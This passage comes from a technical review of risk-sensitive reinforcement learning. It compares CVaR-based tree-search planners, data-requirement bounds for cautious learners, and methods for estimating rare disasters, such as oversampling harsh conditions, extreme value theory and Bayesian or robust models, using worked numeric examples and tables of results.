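If a state has 900 visits to the safe action and 100 to the risky one, its value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10.2) = 3.48. The best available score is 5, so exploration makes the state look worse than it is. The difference fades as the search continues, because a growing share of visits goes to the better action.

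When the search ends, the planner no longer uses the random draws or the bonus. It recommends the action at the root (the top of the tree) whose stored distribution has the highest CVaR.

### How fast the estimate improves

Trinh and colleagues prove that after $n$ simulations, the expected error in the root value is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many simulations. They measure the error against nested CVaR, which applies the risk measure again at every step.

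The rate comes from the averaging. Visits to inferior actions grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, so their share of all visits and the error they cause both shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof assumes a tree of fixed depth, bounded rewards, finitely many possible next states and a single best action at each state. The value estimates at the bottom of the tree must also converge at the same rate.

Compressing the distributions adds an error that more simulations can't remove. This error is on the order of the grid spacing divided by alpha for CATSO, and $\varepsilon/\alpha$ for PATSO with a cap, where $\varepsilon$ is the Wasserstein distance between the merged and unmerged distributions. At an alpha of 0.05, the planner must represent its distributions 20 times as precisely as a planner that maximises the mean to get the same guarantee.

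The guarantee becomes even weaker as the tree gets deeper. In the proof for PATSO, the error bound for an edge includes a factor of 1/alpha and builds on the bound for the states below it. With alpha = 0.05, if these factors multiply across seven levels, the constant includes $20^7$, or 1.28 billion. Actual errors may be far smaller, but a designer can't use the theorem to work out how many simulations are enough.

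The proof for CATSO also requires a grid fixed before the search. In their experiments, Trinh and colleagues used a grid that starts between 0 and 0.01 and stretches whenever a result falls outside it. Stretching prevents the planner from recording a loss of 1000 as a loss of 100, but they describe this version as a heuristic that the proof doesn't cover.

### Five environments

Trinh and colleagues tested the planners in five small simulated environments:

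- **Two-Level Risky Treasure:** the agent can take 2 for certain or enter a branch that pays 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise. Inside the branch, it sees an unreliable hint and can still leave for −1. A return of −10 counts as the disaster.
- **Guarded Maze:** a short route passes a guard, where the reward may be anything from −60 to 60. A severe penalty there is the disaster.
- **Betting Game:** the agent bets some fraction of its money in each of six rounds. Bankruptcy is the disaster.
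- **Risky Shortcut Gridworld:** a short route runs beside a cliff, and in windy cells the agent has a 2% chance of being dragged over it, for a reward of −20.
- **Autonomous Vehicle:** the agent crosses a road network where each type of road has its own random costs. Paying the largest cost on a high-risk road is the disaster.

Trinh and colleagues compared CATSO and PATSO with UCT and two of its variants, MaxUCT and PowerUCT, which combine the estimates from lower in the tree differently. None of these three accounts for risk. Each planner ran with 50 random seeds and 10,000 to 100,000 simulations per seed. For each seed, they then ran the recommended choice 200 times and counted the disasters. The table gives the results at the end of the search, with the three mean-based planners shown as a range.

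| Environment | Alpha | Disasters in 200 runs: mean-based | CATSO | PATSO | CVaR of return: mean-based | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | 0.25 | 119.8 to 120.3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| Guarded Maze | 0.25 | 60.0 to 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.136 to −0.132 | −0.042 | −0.039 |
| Betting Game | 0.25 | 21.1 to 23.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 | about −16 | −5.6 | −13.7 |
| Risky Shortcut | 0.05 | 7.7 to 8.1 | 0 | 0 | −14.6 to −13.3 | 0 | 0 |
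| Autonomous Vehicle | 0.05 | 2.8 to 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | −31.7 to −31.6 | −31.4 | −28.2 |

CATSO and PATSO succeeded most clearly in Risky Shortcut, where neither fell off the cliff in 10,000 runs each, while the mean-based planners fell in about 4% of runs. In Guarded Maze, disasters dropped from about 30% of runs to less than 1% with CATSO and to zero with PATSO.

Neither CATSO nor PATSO is reliably safer than the other. In Autonomous Vehicle, CATSO had as many disasters as the mean-based planners, and its CVaR differed from theirs by no more than the normal variation between seeds. In Betting Game, PATSO cut bankruptcies by more than half but still went bankrupt in about 4% of runs, four times as often as CATSO.

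### What the planners gave up

The mean-based planners lost in Risky Treasure 60% of the time, which is the chance of failure if the agent always goes ahead. Going ahead earns 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × (−10) = 194 on average. CATSO and PATSO avoided every loss of 10 by taking a guaranteed 2 instead.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the objective. The gamble's CVaR is −10 at any alpha up to 0.6, because the tail contains only losses, and it rises above 2 only when alpha exceeds about 0.61. Trinh and colleagues considered alphas only up to 0.25, so the gains did not affect their comparison. If the rewards accurately reflect the value of each outcome, the agent should take the gamble.

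The largest cost in Autonomous Vehicle isn't rare either. Every road has a low, a medium and a high cost, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A highway costs 1, 2 or 10, which averages 4.8. A street costs 2, 3 or 5, which averages 3.4, and a lane always costs 4. A planner that considers only averages would therefore tend to avoid highways, which may be why it had so few disasters.

PATSO's advantage in this environment seems to come mostly from choosing lanes over streets. With an alpha of 0.05, a nested planner treats each road as if its highest cost were certain, so it prefers a lane, which always costs 4, to a street, which can cost 5. Seven stretches of lane cost exactly 28, close to PATSO's CVaR of −28.2. Seven streets would cost 23.8 on average, so if a route of streets was available, PATSO improved its worst cases but added about 4 to the average cost of a trip.

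Trinh and colleagues say the mean-based planners remain competitive on expected return, but their table of final results doesn't include average returns. Except in Risky Treasure, readers can't tell exactly how much reward the planners gave up for fewer disasters.

### Was it the distributions or the goal?

CATSO and PATSO differ from the mean-based planners by both storing return distributions and maximising CVaR. The mean-based planners were not designed to avoid bad outcomes. The results show that a planner designed to improve its worst outcomes often does so, but not how much of the gain comes from storing distributions.

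Two comparisons would help separate the effect of storing distributions from the effect of a cautious goal. One is CATSO with an alpha of 1, which would store distributions but maximise the mean. The other is a search that stores a single risk-adjusted number on each edge, which would have a cautious goal without distributions. Trinh and colleagues included neither, and they did not compare their planners with any other risk-aware search.

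They also tuned alpha separately for each environment, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. They used the chosen value both to plan and to evaluate, so the evaluation measure changed along with the planner. An owner would normally set alpha from their own attitude to risk before seeing results. The evaluation also used static CVaR, although the planners maximised nested CVaR. The theorem therefore doesn't predict the good static scores, though they are encouraging.

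The theorem doesn't predict the disaster counts either. Trinh and colleagues measured how far each planner's root value was from the nested target, the error that the theorem bounds. In all three environments where CATSO and PATSO had different numbers of disasters, the planner with the smaller error had more. In Autonomous Vehicle, for example, CATSO's error was 1.4 and PATSO's was 5.1, but only PATSO avoided every disaster. An accurate estimate of the root value evidently doesn't guarantee a safe choice.

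The tests also provide little evidence about events as rare as the risky action's disaster. The mean-based planners had disasters in about 1.4% to 60% of runs. A search with 10,000 or more simulations would sample disasters this common many times, but a one-in-a-thousand disaster several steps down the tree would be much harder to find.

### Caution without stored distributions

Santos and colleagues built a search of the kind missing from that comparison. It stores one entropic risk estimate per action instead of a return distribution. The risk-aversion coefficient, $\beta$, shrinks to $\beta\gamma^h$ at depth $h$, so the search optimises the entropic risk of the whole discounted return.

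Santos and colleagues prove that the error in this search also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bound includes a factor of $e^{2\beta R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible size of a return. If $R$ is 1000 and $\beta$ is 0.0026, which is about where the agent starts to refuse the risky action, the factor is 181. If $\beta$ is 0.01, it is about 485 million. The guarantee is therefore much weaker when the agent is extremely cautious about large losses, even though this search doesn't store distributions.

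Hayes and colleagues call their planner distributional, but it doesn't store return distributions either. It keeps several running averages of utility on each edge. A simulated coin toss determines whether a new result enters each average, so the averages differ slightly. To select an action, the planner picks one of each action's averages at random and takes the action with the highest. The spread among an action's averages reflects uncertainty about its expected utility. As the number of simulations grows, these averages converge on the same value, however widely the returns vary.

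This planner is sensitive to risk because it applies a curved utility function to the total reward, including reward collected before the search began. Including that earlier reward serves the same purpose as adding stock to the state. In a small investment test, the agent could put between 0 and 3 euros into a stock at each step, and under the cautious utility function that Hayes and colleagues chose, the best policy was to invest nothing. Their planner found this policy after about 400 episodes, while Q-learning, which learns expected returns, did not settle on a stable policy.

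Another test, Fishwood, shows more clearly the value of counting past rewards, which in this task helped more than storing a distribution of future returns. The agent spends 13 steps catching fish or gathering wood, and each fish is worth something only with two pieces of wood to cook it. C51, which stores return distributions but ignores what the agent has already collected, failed to learn a useful policy. A policy-gradient method that counted past rewards but stored no distributions did better, and the tree search did best.

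### Distributions used for exploration

Tree search used distributions before either of these planners existed. Bai, Wu and Chen (2013), in *Bayesian Mixture Modelling and Inference based Thompson Sampling in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, modelled the accumulated reward of each action as a mixture of Normal distributions. They used this model to decide which actions to explore, not to avoid bad outcomes. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Thompson Sampling Based Monte-Carlo Planning in POMDPs*, extended the approach to problems where the agent can't observe the full state.

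Trinh and colleagues object that such models can obscure the lower tail. For example, a single Normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the risky action's returns has a CVaR of about −57 at an alpha of 0.05, much worse than the true −10.2. At an alpha of 0.001, its CVaR is about −98, although the true value is −1000. The Normal distribution spreads the disaster's variance over moderate losses that never happen and gives the real loss almost no probability. A mixture can do better if the disaster leads to a separate state with its own component.

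### A limit on the worst costs

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, keep rewards and safety costs separate. Their planner, CVaR-MCTS, maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost of the worst outcomes below a budget. For a single type of cost, it selects the action with the highest

$$\bar Q + b_R - \lambda\,\bigl(\hat C + b_C - B\bigr)$$

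Here $\bar Q$ is the action's average reward, $\hat C$ is its estimated average cost in the worst fraction alpha of outcomes, and $B$ is the remaining budget. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the planner penalizes risk. It rises when $\hat C$ exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. The terms $b_R$ and $b_C$ raise the estimates of an action's reward and cost when the planner has rarely tried it, and they shrink as the planner tries it more often.

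The safety guarantee takes a lot of data. Once the estimated cost meets the budget, the true cost exceeds it by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if every state in the tree has at least

$$\frac{4\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\alpha^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

visits. With an alpha of 0.1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 148,000 visits per state. Halving alpha multiplies the requirement by four.

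A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin for states with few visits. It assumes the true distribution may be up to a Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt{N}$ from the observed one after $N$ visits, and uses an upper bound on the worst-case cost. The designer has to choose $\varepsilon_0$, and the guarantee's confidence level depends on that choice.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in four simulated traffic tasks, with 30 runs each and an alpha of 0.1. The table shows the results for the highway task. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower costs are better.

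| Planner | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| Risk-averse tree search | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |

The planners ranked the same on the other three tasks. The new planners had lower costs than ordinary search and also earned about twice the reward. This is surprising because a planner that maximises reward without restrictions should earn at least as much as one with a safety limit, provided that both search well. Either the ordinary planner searched poorly, or its crashes also reduced its reward. Either way, part of the gain comes from better driving in general rather than from attention to the tail. The costs also suggest this, since ordinary search did badly on average as well as in its worst tenth of outcomes.

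The reported costs also don't show whether the planners stayed within their limit of 0.2 per step, or 4 over a 20-step task. If the costs are totals, even ordinary tree search was far below the limit in every task. If they are averages per step, W-MCTS exceeded it in all four.

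## How can an agent estimate disasters it has rarely or never seen?

The calculations so far have mostly taken the risky action's one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster as known. An agent that learns from experience has to estimate it. But 1000 trials have a 37% chance of including no disaster, and the agent needs about 3000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. One disaster is still weak evidence of how often disasters happen. To estimate the probability to within about 10%, the agent needs to see roughly 100 disasters, which takes about 100,000 trials.

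Maximising CVaR makes the estimation harder. If the agent accepts a typical error of 1 in its score for the risky action, it needs about 1000 trials when the score is the mean return and about 400,000 when it is CVaR at a level of 0.05. This is because an error in the estimated probability affects the CVaR score 20 times as much, and shrinking an error by a factor of 20 takes 400 times as many trials.

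### How much data a cautious learner needs

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, worked out how the need for data depends on alpha when the agent maximises static CVaR, which measures risk once, on the whole return. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and measure an agent's regret, the total CVaR it gives up while learning compared with following the best policy from the first episode. For any algorithm, there is a task with $S$ states and $A$ actions in which the regret after $K$ episodes is at least of the order of

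$$\sqrt{\frac{S A K}{\alpha}}$$

Dividing by $K$ gives the average regret per episode. Halving alpha doubles the number of episodes the agent needs to keep that average the same.

The proof uses pairs of actions that are hard to tell apart. For example, two actions might pay 1 when they succeed and 0 when they fail, with failure rates of 5% and 4%. Their means differ by only 0.01, but at a level of 0.05 the first has a CVaR of 0 and the second has a CVaR of 0.2, so an agent that picks the wrong one loses 0.2 in CVaR. At a level of 0.005, failure rates of 0.5% and 0.4% produce the same gap in CVaR, but the agent sees a tenth as many failures and needs about ten times as many trials to find the better action.

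Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that plans with the stock and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Its regret matches the lower bound if returns vary continuously. If returns jump between separate values, as the risky action's do, the guarantee is weaker, and halving alpha quadruples the number of episodes known to be enough. For a single choice repeated many times, they prove the stronger guarantee for all returns.

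Nested CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step, needs more data. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study an agent with a simulator that it can start from any state and action. They prove that a number of samples proportional to 1/alpha² is enough, but their lower bound on the number needed grows only as 1/alpha. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, have since proved a lower bound that grows as 1/alpha². So in the hardest tasks, halving alpha quadruples the data an agent needs.

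The result covers a whole family of measures, of the form

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(Z) = \sup_{\eta}\bigl\{\eta + \mathbb{E}[\,u(Z-\eta)\,]\bigr\}$$

The agent sets aside an amount $\eta$ and judges the rest with a utility function $u$. CVaR is the case in which $u$ gives surpluses zero weight and shortfalls a weight of $1/\alpha$, which yields Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula again. For CVaR, the lower bound grows with the square of the utility of the largest possible shortfall, which is why it contains $1/\alpha^2$.

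With a simulator that can start in any state, an agent can learn about dangerous states without first having to reach them. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study nested CVaR without such a simulator. When alpha is small, their regret bound includes the factor $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy visits any state at a given step. The factor also appears in their lower bound, so a better algorithm cannot remove it. If an agent reaches a dangerous state in only one episode out of 1000, the factor is about 32, and holding average regret constant takes about 1000 times as many episodes. An agent that maximises the mean can do well while knowing little about such a state, because the state contributes little to the average. Under nested CVaR, however, the state may dominate the score no matter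 how rarely the agent reaches it.

Mortensen and Talebi prove that no finite number of samples is enough in general for the worst-case measure. Their argument compares an action that always leads to a good state with one that leads to a bad state once in a million tries. The worst-case scores of these actions are far apart, but their samples look identical for a long time. An algorithm that must be right at least 95% of the time in both cases needs at least 2.3 million samples. Since the bad transition could be rarer still, no number covers every case. Deng and colleagues obtain a finite figure for the nested worst case by stating it in terms of $p_{\min}$, the probability of the rarest possible transition. The number of samples needed grows as $1/p_{\min}$, so a designer must have some idea of $p_{\min}$ to use the result.

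### Making bad conditions common during training

All these results assume that the agent encounters disasters at their natural rate, but a designer with a simulator can make them more frequent. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) propose a systematic way to do so in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* and show that ordinary training on the worst outcomes can fail even when the simulator produces plenty of them.

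Their main example, the Guarded Maze, has a short route past a zone that may contain a guard. The guard is there in 20% of episodes and imposes a penalty that averages 32 but can be much larger. Reaching the goal adds 16 to the return, and each step subtracts 1, up to a total of 32. The average penalty over all trips past the zone is only 6.4, so the short route has the higher mean return. But in the worst 5% of those trips the penalty averages about 76, so the long route has the better CVaR at a level of 0.05.

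Greenberg and colleagues trained agents by policy gradient, a method that runs a batch of episodes and then adjusts the policy to make the actions from better episodes more likely. The standard CVaR version uses only the worst episodes in the batch, which at a level of 0.05 means 20 out of 400. This wastes 95% of the data and, more seriously, can prevent the agent from learning. The method weights each of the worst episodes by how far its return falls below the cutoff for the worst 5%. An untrained agent often wanders until the step penalties reach their limit, for a return of −32. The 20 worst episodes then all have that same return, so their weights are zero and the policy doesn't change.

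Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". At times during training, their agent took the long route in as many as half of its episodes. None of those episodes was ever among the worst 5%, so the optimiser never learned from them. If a fraction $\beta$ of episodes share the lowest return and $\beta$ is greater than alpha, the probability that the agent escapes within $n$ updates is at most

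$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes in a batch. With 400 episodes, an alpha of 0.05 and a quarter of episodes stuck at the bottom, the chance of escape within a million updates is less than one in ten million. Larger batches make it smaller still. Starting from a policy trained to maximise the mean doesn't help in the maze either, because that policy already prefers the short route. Greenberg and colleagues report similar failures in agents that learn return distributions.

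Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The optimiser starts at a level of 1, where it learns from every episode, and lowers the level to the target over the first 80% of training. Meanwhile, a separate sampler uses the cross-entropy method to make the conditions harsher. The designer specifies which conditions the simulator can vary, such as how often a guard appears and how much it charges. After each batch, the sampler refits the distribution of conditions to the episodes with the lowest returns, usually the worst fifth. If the agent is using the short route, nearly all of these have a guard, so guards become more common in the next batch, and expensive guards after that. One episode in five still comes from the original conditions. These episodes let the sampler estimate how bad the true worst 5% is and reveal any new danger that arises as the policy changes.

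The agent needs both parts to learn the long route in the maze. With only the gradual change of risk level, it sees the long route succeed but learns the short one, because early in training it is close to maximising the mean. With only the sampler, it still doesn't learn from successful episodes. With both, it sees successful episodes while guards are common enough to make the short route look bad.

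Training under harsher conditions distorts the agent's estimates unless each return is multiplied by an importance weight, which is the true probability of the episode's conditions divided by the probability with which the sampler chose them. Suppose a simulator produces the risky action's disaster with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001. Each disaster then gets a weight of 0.01, and each ordinary result gets 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. The expected weighted average return is still 8.99, but 1000 trials include about 100 disasters. These trials give as precise an estimate of the disaster's contribution as about 111,000 trials at the true probability would.

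For policy gradients, Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling exactly from the worst fraction alpha of outcomes reduces the variance of each update by a factor of at least 1/alpha. Real samplers only approximate this distribution. A few very large weights can also make the updates erratic, so the researchers limited every weight to between 1/5 and 5 in their experiments. In the example above, this limit would raise the disaster's weight from 0.01 to 0.2, so the agent would treat the disaster as about 20 times as likely as it is. That error makes the agent more cautious, but the limit could also make it underestimate a danger that the sampler rarely chose.

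The most relevant test of CeSoR is a driving game in which the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. At each of 20 moments, the leading car brakes hard with probability 0.002, so about 4% of episodes include an emergency stop. CeSoR reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. It kept a larger distance from the leading car and avoided the rare accidents that the agent trained on the mean had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the mean-trained agent in the worst 1% of episodes, which suggests that much of CeSoR's gain over the standard method comes from fixing a flaw in how that method trains.

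In a third test, the agents rented servers to handle requests that occasionally surged. The standard CVaR method paid for eight servers at all times, while CeSoR normally kept five and added more during a surge. CeSoR improved the worst outcomes and lost less average performance.

These gains depend on the designer knowing which conditions to vary. In a large portfolio of complicated financial contracts, nobody may know which combination of market movements would be ruinous, as Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) point out in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*. A sampler also can only raise the frequency of events the designer has listed. The driving agent could practise for emergency stops because the designers had included them among the leading car's actions.

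### Extrapolating from near-disasters

When a designer can't produce more disasters, an agent may still be able to learn about them from outcomes that were bad but not disastrous. Engineers and insurers do this with extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small observations. Its Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem implies that, for a wide range of distributions, the tails beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold all have nearly the same form.

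In terms of rewards, choose a low threshold $u$ and consider the runs whose return $Z$ falls below it. The shortfall $Y = u - Z$ then approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

$$\Pr(Y \le y \mid Z < u) \approx 1 - \Bigl(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Bigr)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of a shortfall, and the shape $\xi$ sets how slowly the probability of larger ones falls. Far into the tail, a shortfall twice as large is about ten times less likely when $\xi = 0.3$, but less than six times less likely when $\xi = 0.4$. When $\xi = 0$, the distribution is exponential, and the probability falls faster than in either case.

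For any level alpha below the probability of crossing the threshold, and any nonzero shape below 1, the CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \approx u - \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\Bigl[1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\Bigr], \qquad s = \frac{\Pr(Z<u)}{\alpha}$$

Suppose 5% of runs return less than −100, and the shortfalls below that level have a scale of 20. For the worst 0.1% of runs, $s$ is 0.05/0.001, or 50. If the shape is 0.3, the term in brackets is 8.45. Multiplying it by 20/0.7 gives 241, so the average return in those runs, the CVaR, is about −341. The table shows how the CVaR depends on the shape.

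| Shape | CVaR at 0.05 | CVaR at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −120 | −198 |
| 0.3 | −129 | −341 |
| 0.4 | −133 | −448 |
| 0.6 | −150 | −938 |
| 0.8 | −200 | −2933 |

Shapes of 0.3 and 0.4 give nearly the same average for the worst 5%, but they differ by more than 100 at the level the agent cares about. In 1000 runs, only 50 would fall below the threshold. The estimated shape would then have a standard error of about 0.18, by the usual large-sample formula for a maximum-likelihood fit, so both values, and several others in the table, would be compatible with the same data. Estimating the worst 0.1% directly from the runs is worse, because the estimate would depend on a single run.

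If the threshold is too close to ordinary returns, the Pareto formula may not fit, and if it is too extreme, few runs remain to fit the formula to. Davar and colleagues' program tries 20 thresholds, which leave between 21% and 2% of runs in the tail, and uses statistical tests to select the least extreme one at which the formula fits. If the formula fits at none of them, the program averages the worst runs directly instead.

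### What the experiments found

Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) were early to combine this method with learned return distributions in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*. They had noticed that quantile regression is noisy where outcomes are sparse, because the variance of an estimated quantile is inversely proportional to the square of the probability density there. Their agent learns ordinary quantiles for the best 96% of returns and a Pareto tail for the worst 4%, with a separate scale and shape for each state and action.

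One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each step over a speed limit carried a 5% chance of a penalty of 50. The new agent was over the limit 2.87% of the time, compared with 16.55% to 41.3% for three other risk-averse agents, and its total reward was close to that of the best of them. With a walking robot, it again broke the limit least often, but its total reward was 173, compared with 588 for the highest-scoring agent. These penalties were not very rare. A robot received an average of five for every 100 steps over the limit, so agents had many chances to learn from them.

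Davar and colleagues studied rarer events and built the Pareto estimate into a policy gradient method. In a controlled test, they simulated 2000 total losses at a time and optimised the worst 0.2%, which is only four losses. Their method found the best policy faster than one that averaged those four, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier. But the simulated losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, so the test shows how the method performs when its central assumption is true.

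They also applied the Pareto method to hedging, in which a financial firm trades to offset the risk of an option it has sold. The policy had one adjustable number, the share of a certain risk to cancel, and the goal was the best CVaR at a level of 0.001. They ran a million simulations for each of several settings and estimated that the best share was about 0.6. The Pareto method came closer to that answer than direct averaging did, and its advantage was larger with 1000 simulated price histories per update than with 10,000. Neither method settled on it exactly, because both are biased when the sample is small.

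Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extended the approach to neural networks with thousands of parameters in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. They trained two networks to hedge an option on a stock that occasionally jumps in price, again at a level of 0.001. One network used the Pareto estimate and the other averaged the worst outcomes directly. The table shows results on new price histories, first for an ordinary sample and then for only the 0.1% in which the option paid out most.

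| Price histories | Result | Direct averaging | Pareto estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary | Average | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 100,000 ordinary | Worst | −50.09 | −48.80 |
| 3000 extreme | Average | −17.49 | −10.03 |
| 3000 extreme | 0.05 quantile | −49.22 | −35.46 |
| 3000 extreme | Worst | −114.27 | −84.36 |

The improvement in the extreme cases is large, and it persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin cut the number of training histories from 400,000 to 50,000. It barely affects the overall average, since a gain of 7.5 in one case out of 1000 adds less than 0.01. But in a separate comparison of training runs, the two methods reached similar CVaRs at 0.001 after about 20 passes through the data. The extreme cases are those with the largest option payouts, which are not necessarily the cases where a given hedging policy does worst. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result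 as an equal reduction in overall risk.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the Pareto tail as a safety margin in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent maximises its average reward but must keep an extreme quantile of its safety costs below a limit. In simulations where robots had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, the agent soon brought its costs below the limit of 25 and kept them there for the rest of training. An agent that modelled costs with a normal distribution exceeded the limit in some tasks. Ten tail samples per fit were enough in one task and a little over 20 in another. The plots show average costs, so individual runs may still have exceeded the limit. Gao and colleagues also found that the Pareto formula can fit poorly when extreme costs are only slightly higher than normal ones.

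The risky action returns either 10 or −1000. After 1000 trials without a disaster, there are no shortfalls to fit, and no choice of threshold would reveal that −1000 is possible. Extrapolation works when the causes of small losses can also produce large ones, as with market movements or rising floodwater. A record of a delivery robot's delays might predict its longest delay, but it contains no information about battery fires.

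### When the average has no limit

As the shape approaches 1, the estimated CVaR falls without limit. At a shape of 1 or more, the mean return is minus infinity, and so is CVaR at every level. With a shape of exactly 1, a shortfall ten times as large is about a tenth as likely, so each tenfold range of shortfalls adds about the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many such ranges.

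An agent can't easily detect this from experience, because the average of any finite sample is finite. The estimate just keeps getting worse as the agent collects more data, with sudden drops whenever it meets a new record loss. Some of the methods above also rule out such tails in advance. Davar and colleagues reject fits with a shape above 0.9 to stop the CVaR estimate from exploding. For their hedging test, they estimated the shape from the average $\bar Y$ and variance $S^2$ of the shortfalls, as Pérez Mendoza and Godin do:

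$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\bar Y^2}{2S^2}$$

This formula always gives a value below 0.5. It is suitable for tails known to be moderate, but it can't be used to detect tails too heavy for an average to be meaningful.

Quantiles remain finite. With a shape of 1 and the other figures unchanged, the 0.001 quantile is −1080, although the average beyond it is minus infinity. A designer can also set a limit on losses if a natural one exists, such as the total a company owns. That makes CVaR finite, but the score may then depend more on the chosen limit than on the agent's observations. The data requirements from Wang, Deng and their colleagues don't apply to such tails, because they assume that returns or rewards lie within a known range.

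### Representing doubt about the model

Another approach is to track the agent's uncertainty about its environment. In *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) treat the environment's transition probabilities as uncertain. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible model of the environment, and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. A policy has an expected return under each model, so the agent's uncertainty about the model produces a distribution of expected returns, which Luis and colleagues call the value distribution.

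For example, an agent might start with three equally plausible values for the probability that the risky action causes a disaster. The table shows how 1000 trials without a disaster would change its beliefs.

| Probability of disaster | Mean return | Belief before | Belief after 1000 good trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.90 | 33.3% | 71.1% |
| 1 in 1000 | 8.99 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 in 100 | −0.10 | 33.3% | 0.003% |

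Before the trials, the risky option averages 6.26 over the three models, so an agent that maximises this average takes the risk. An agent that is cautious about its model plans for the worst third of its beliefs. It expects −0.10 from the risk, so it takes the safe 5. The trials nearly rule out the worst model, and both agents then take the risk.

The value distribution reflects only the agent's uncertainty about the model, so the agent still needs a return distribution to represent the chance of the disaster itself. Combining the two gives a disaster probability, averaged over the three models, of about 0.00036 after the good trials. The risky action's CVaR at 0.05 is then 2.72, so an agent that maximises CVaR still declines it.

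Luis and colleagues use their value distribution mainly to guide exploration, since an agent has something to learn where it is uncertain. Their exact theory requires that a run never visit the same state twice. They also describe earlier work that uses a group of neural networks, each of which learns its own return distribution. The spread within each distribution reflects chance, and the disagreement between networks reflects lack of knowledge. However, if all the networks learn from the same disaster-free data, they may agree and all be wrong.

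A prior lets an agent account for a disaster it has never seen, but the results depend heavily on which prior the designer picks. With a uniform prior over disaster probabilities from 0 to 1, after 1000 trials without a disaster the agent estimates a 1 in 1002 chance of disaster on the next trial. Its CVaR at 0.05 is about −10.2, which is almost exactly right. Another reasonable-looking prior has a density proportional to $p^{-0.9}$, which puts half of its weight on probabilities below about 1 in 1000. After the same trials, an agent with this prior estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 and a CVaR of 7.98, so it takes the risky action. The designer can't tell from the data which prior was better until a disaster happens or the agent has gone much longer without one.

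In robust planning, the agent considers a set of models compatible with its data and prepares for the worst of them, so it doesn't have to choose a prior. After $n$ good trials and no disaster, it can rule out, at 95% confidence, any disaster probability above roughly $3/n$. After 500 good trials, the highest remaining probability is about 0.006, which gives the risky action a mean of 3.97, so a robust agent that otherwise maximises the mean takes the safe 5. It switches to the risky action after about 604 good trials. An agent that applies the same test to CVaR at 0.05 needs about 12,100 good trials. Luis and colleagues note that robust planners tend to be too conservative in practice, and that some researchers prefer to average over the models.

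Maximising CVaR already gives some of this protection, since it allows for probabilities up to 1/alpha times as high as estimated. Suppose the level is 0.05 and an agent believes the risky action's disaster happens once in 20,000 trials, when the true rate is once in 1000. The agent gives the action a score of 8.99. That score equals the action's true mean return but is far above its true CVaR of −10.2, so the agent still takes the risk.

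An agent that relies on observed frequencies assigns zero probability to a disaster it has not yet seen, and CVaR gives no protection against a disaster whose estimated probability is zero. The Bayesian and robust agents avoid this mistake only because their models include a return of −1000 as a possible outcome and treat its probability as uncertain. A designer can add other failures to the model in the same way, with a guess at the size of each loss and a small probability or a range of probabilities. This requires knowledge from outside the agent's own experience, such as accident reports from similar systems or an engineer's analysis of how a part might break.

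## What have risk-sensitive agents with learned distributions achieved?

When a task has too many states to list, a neural network can learn the return distributions, and the agent can choose actions by applying a risk measure to them. Researchers have built such agents for trading, spacecraft planning, driving and walking. The most informative studies compare a cautious agent with one that has the same network but maximises the mean return, so any difference between the two comes from their goals. The tree-search experiments lacked this comparison.

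### Spectral measures in trading and landing

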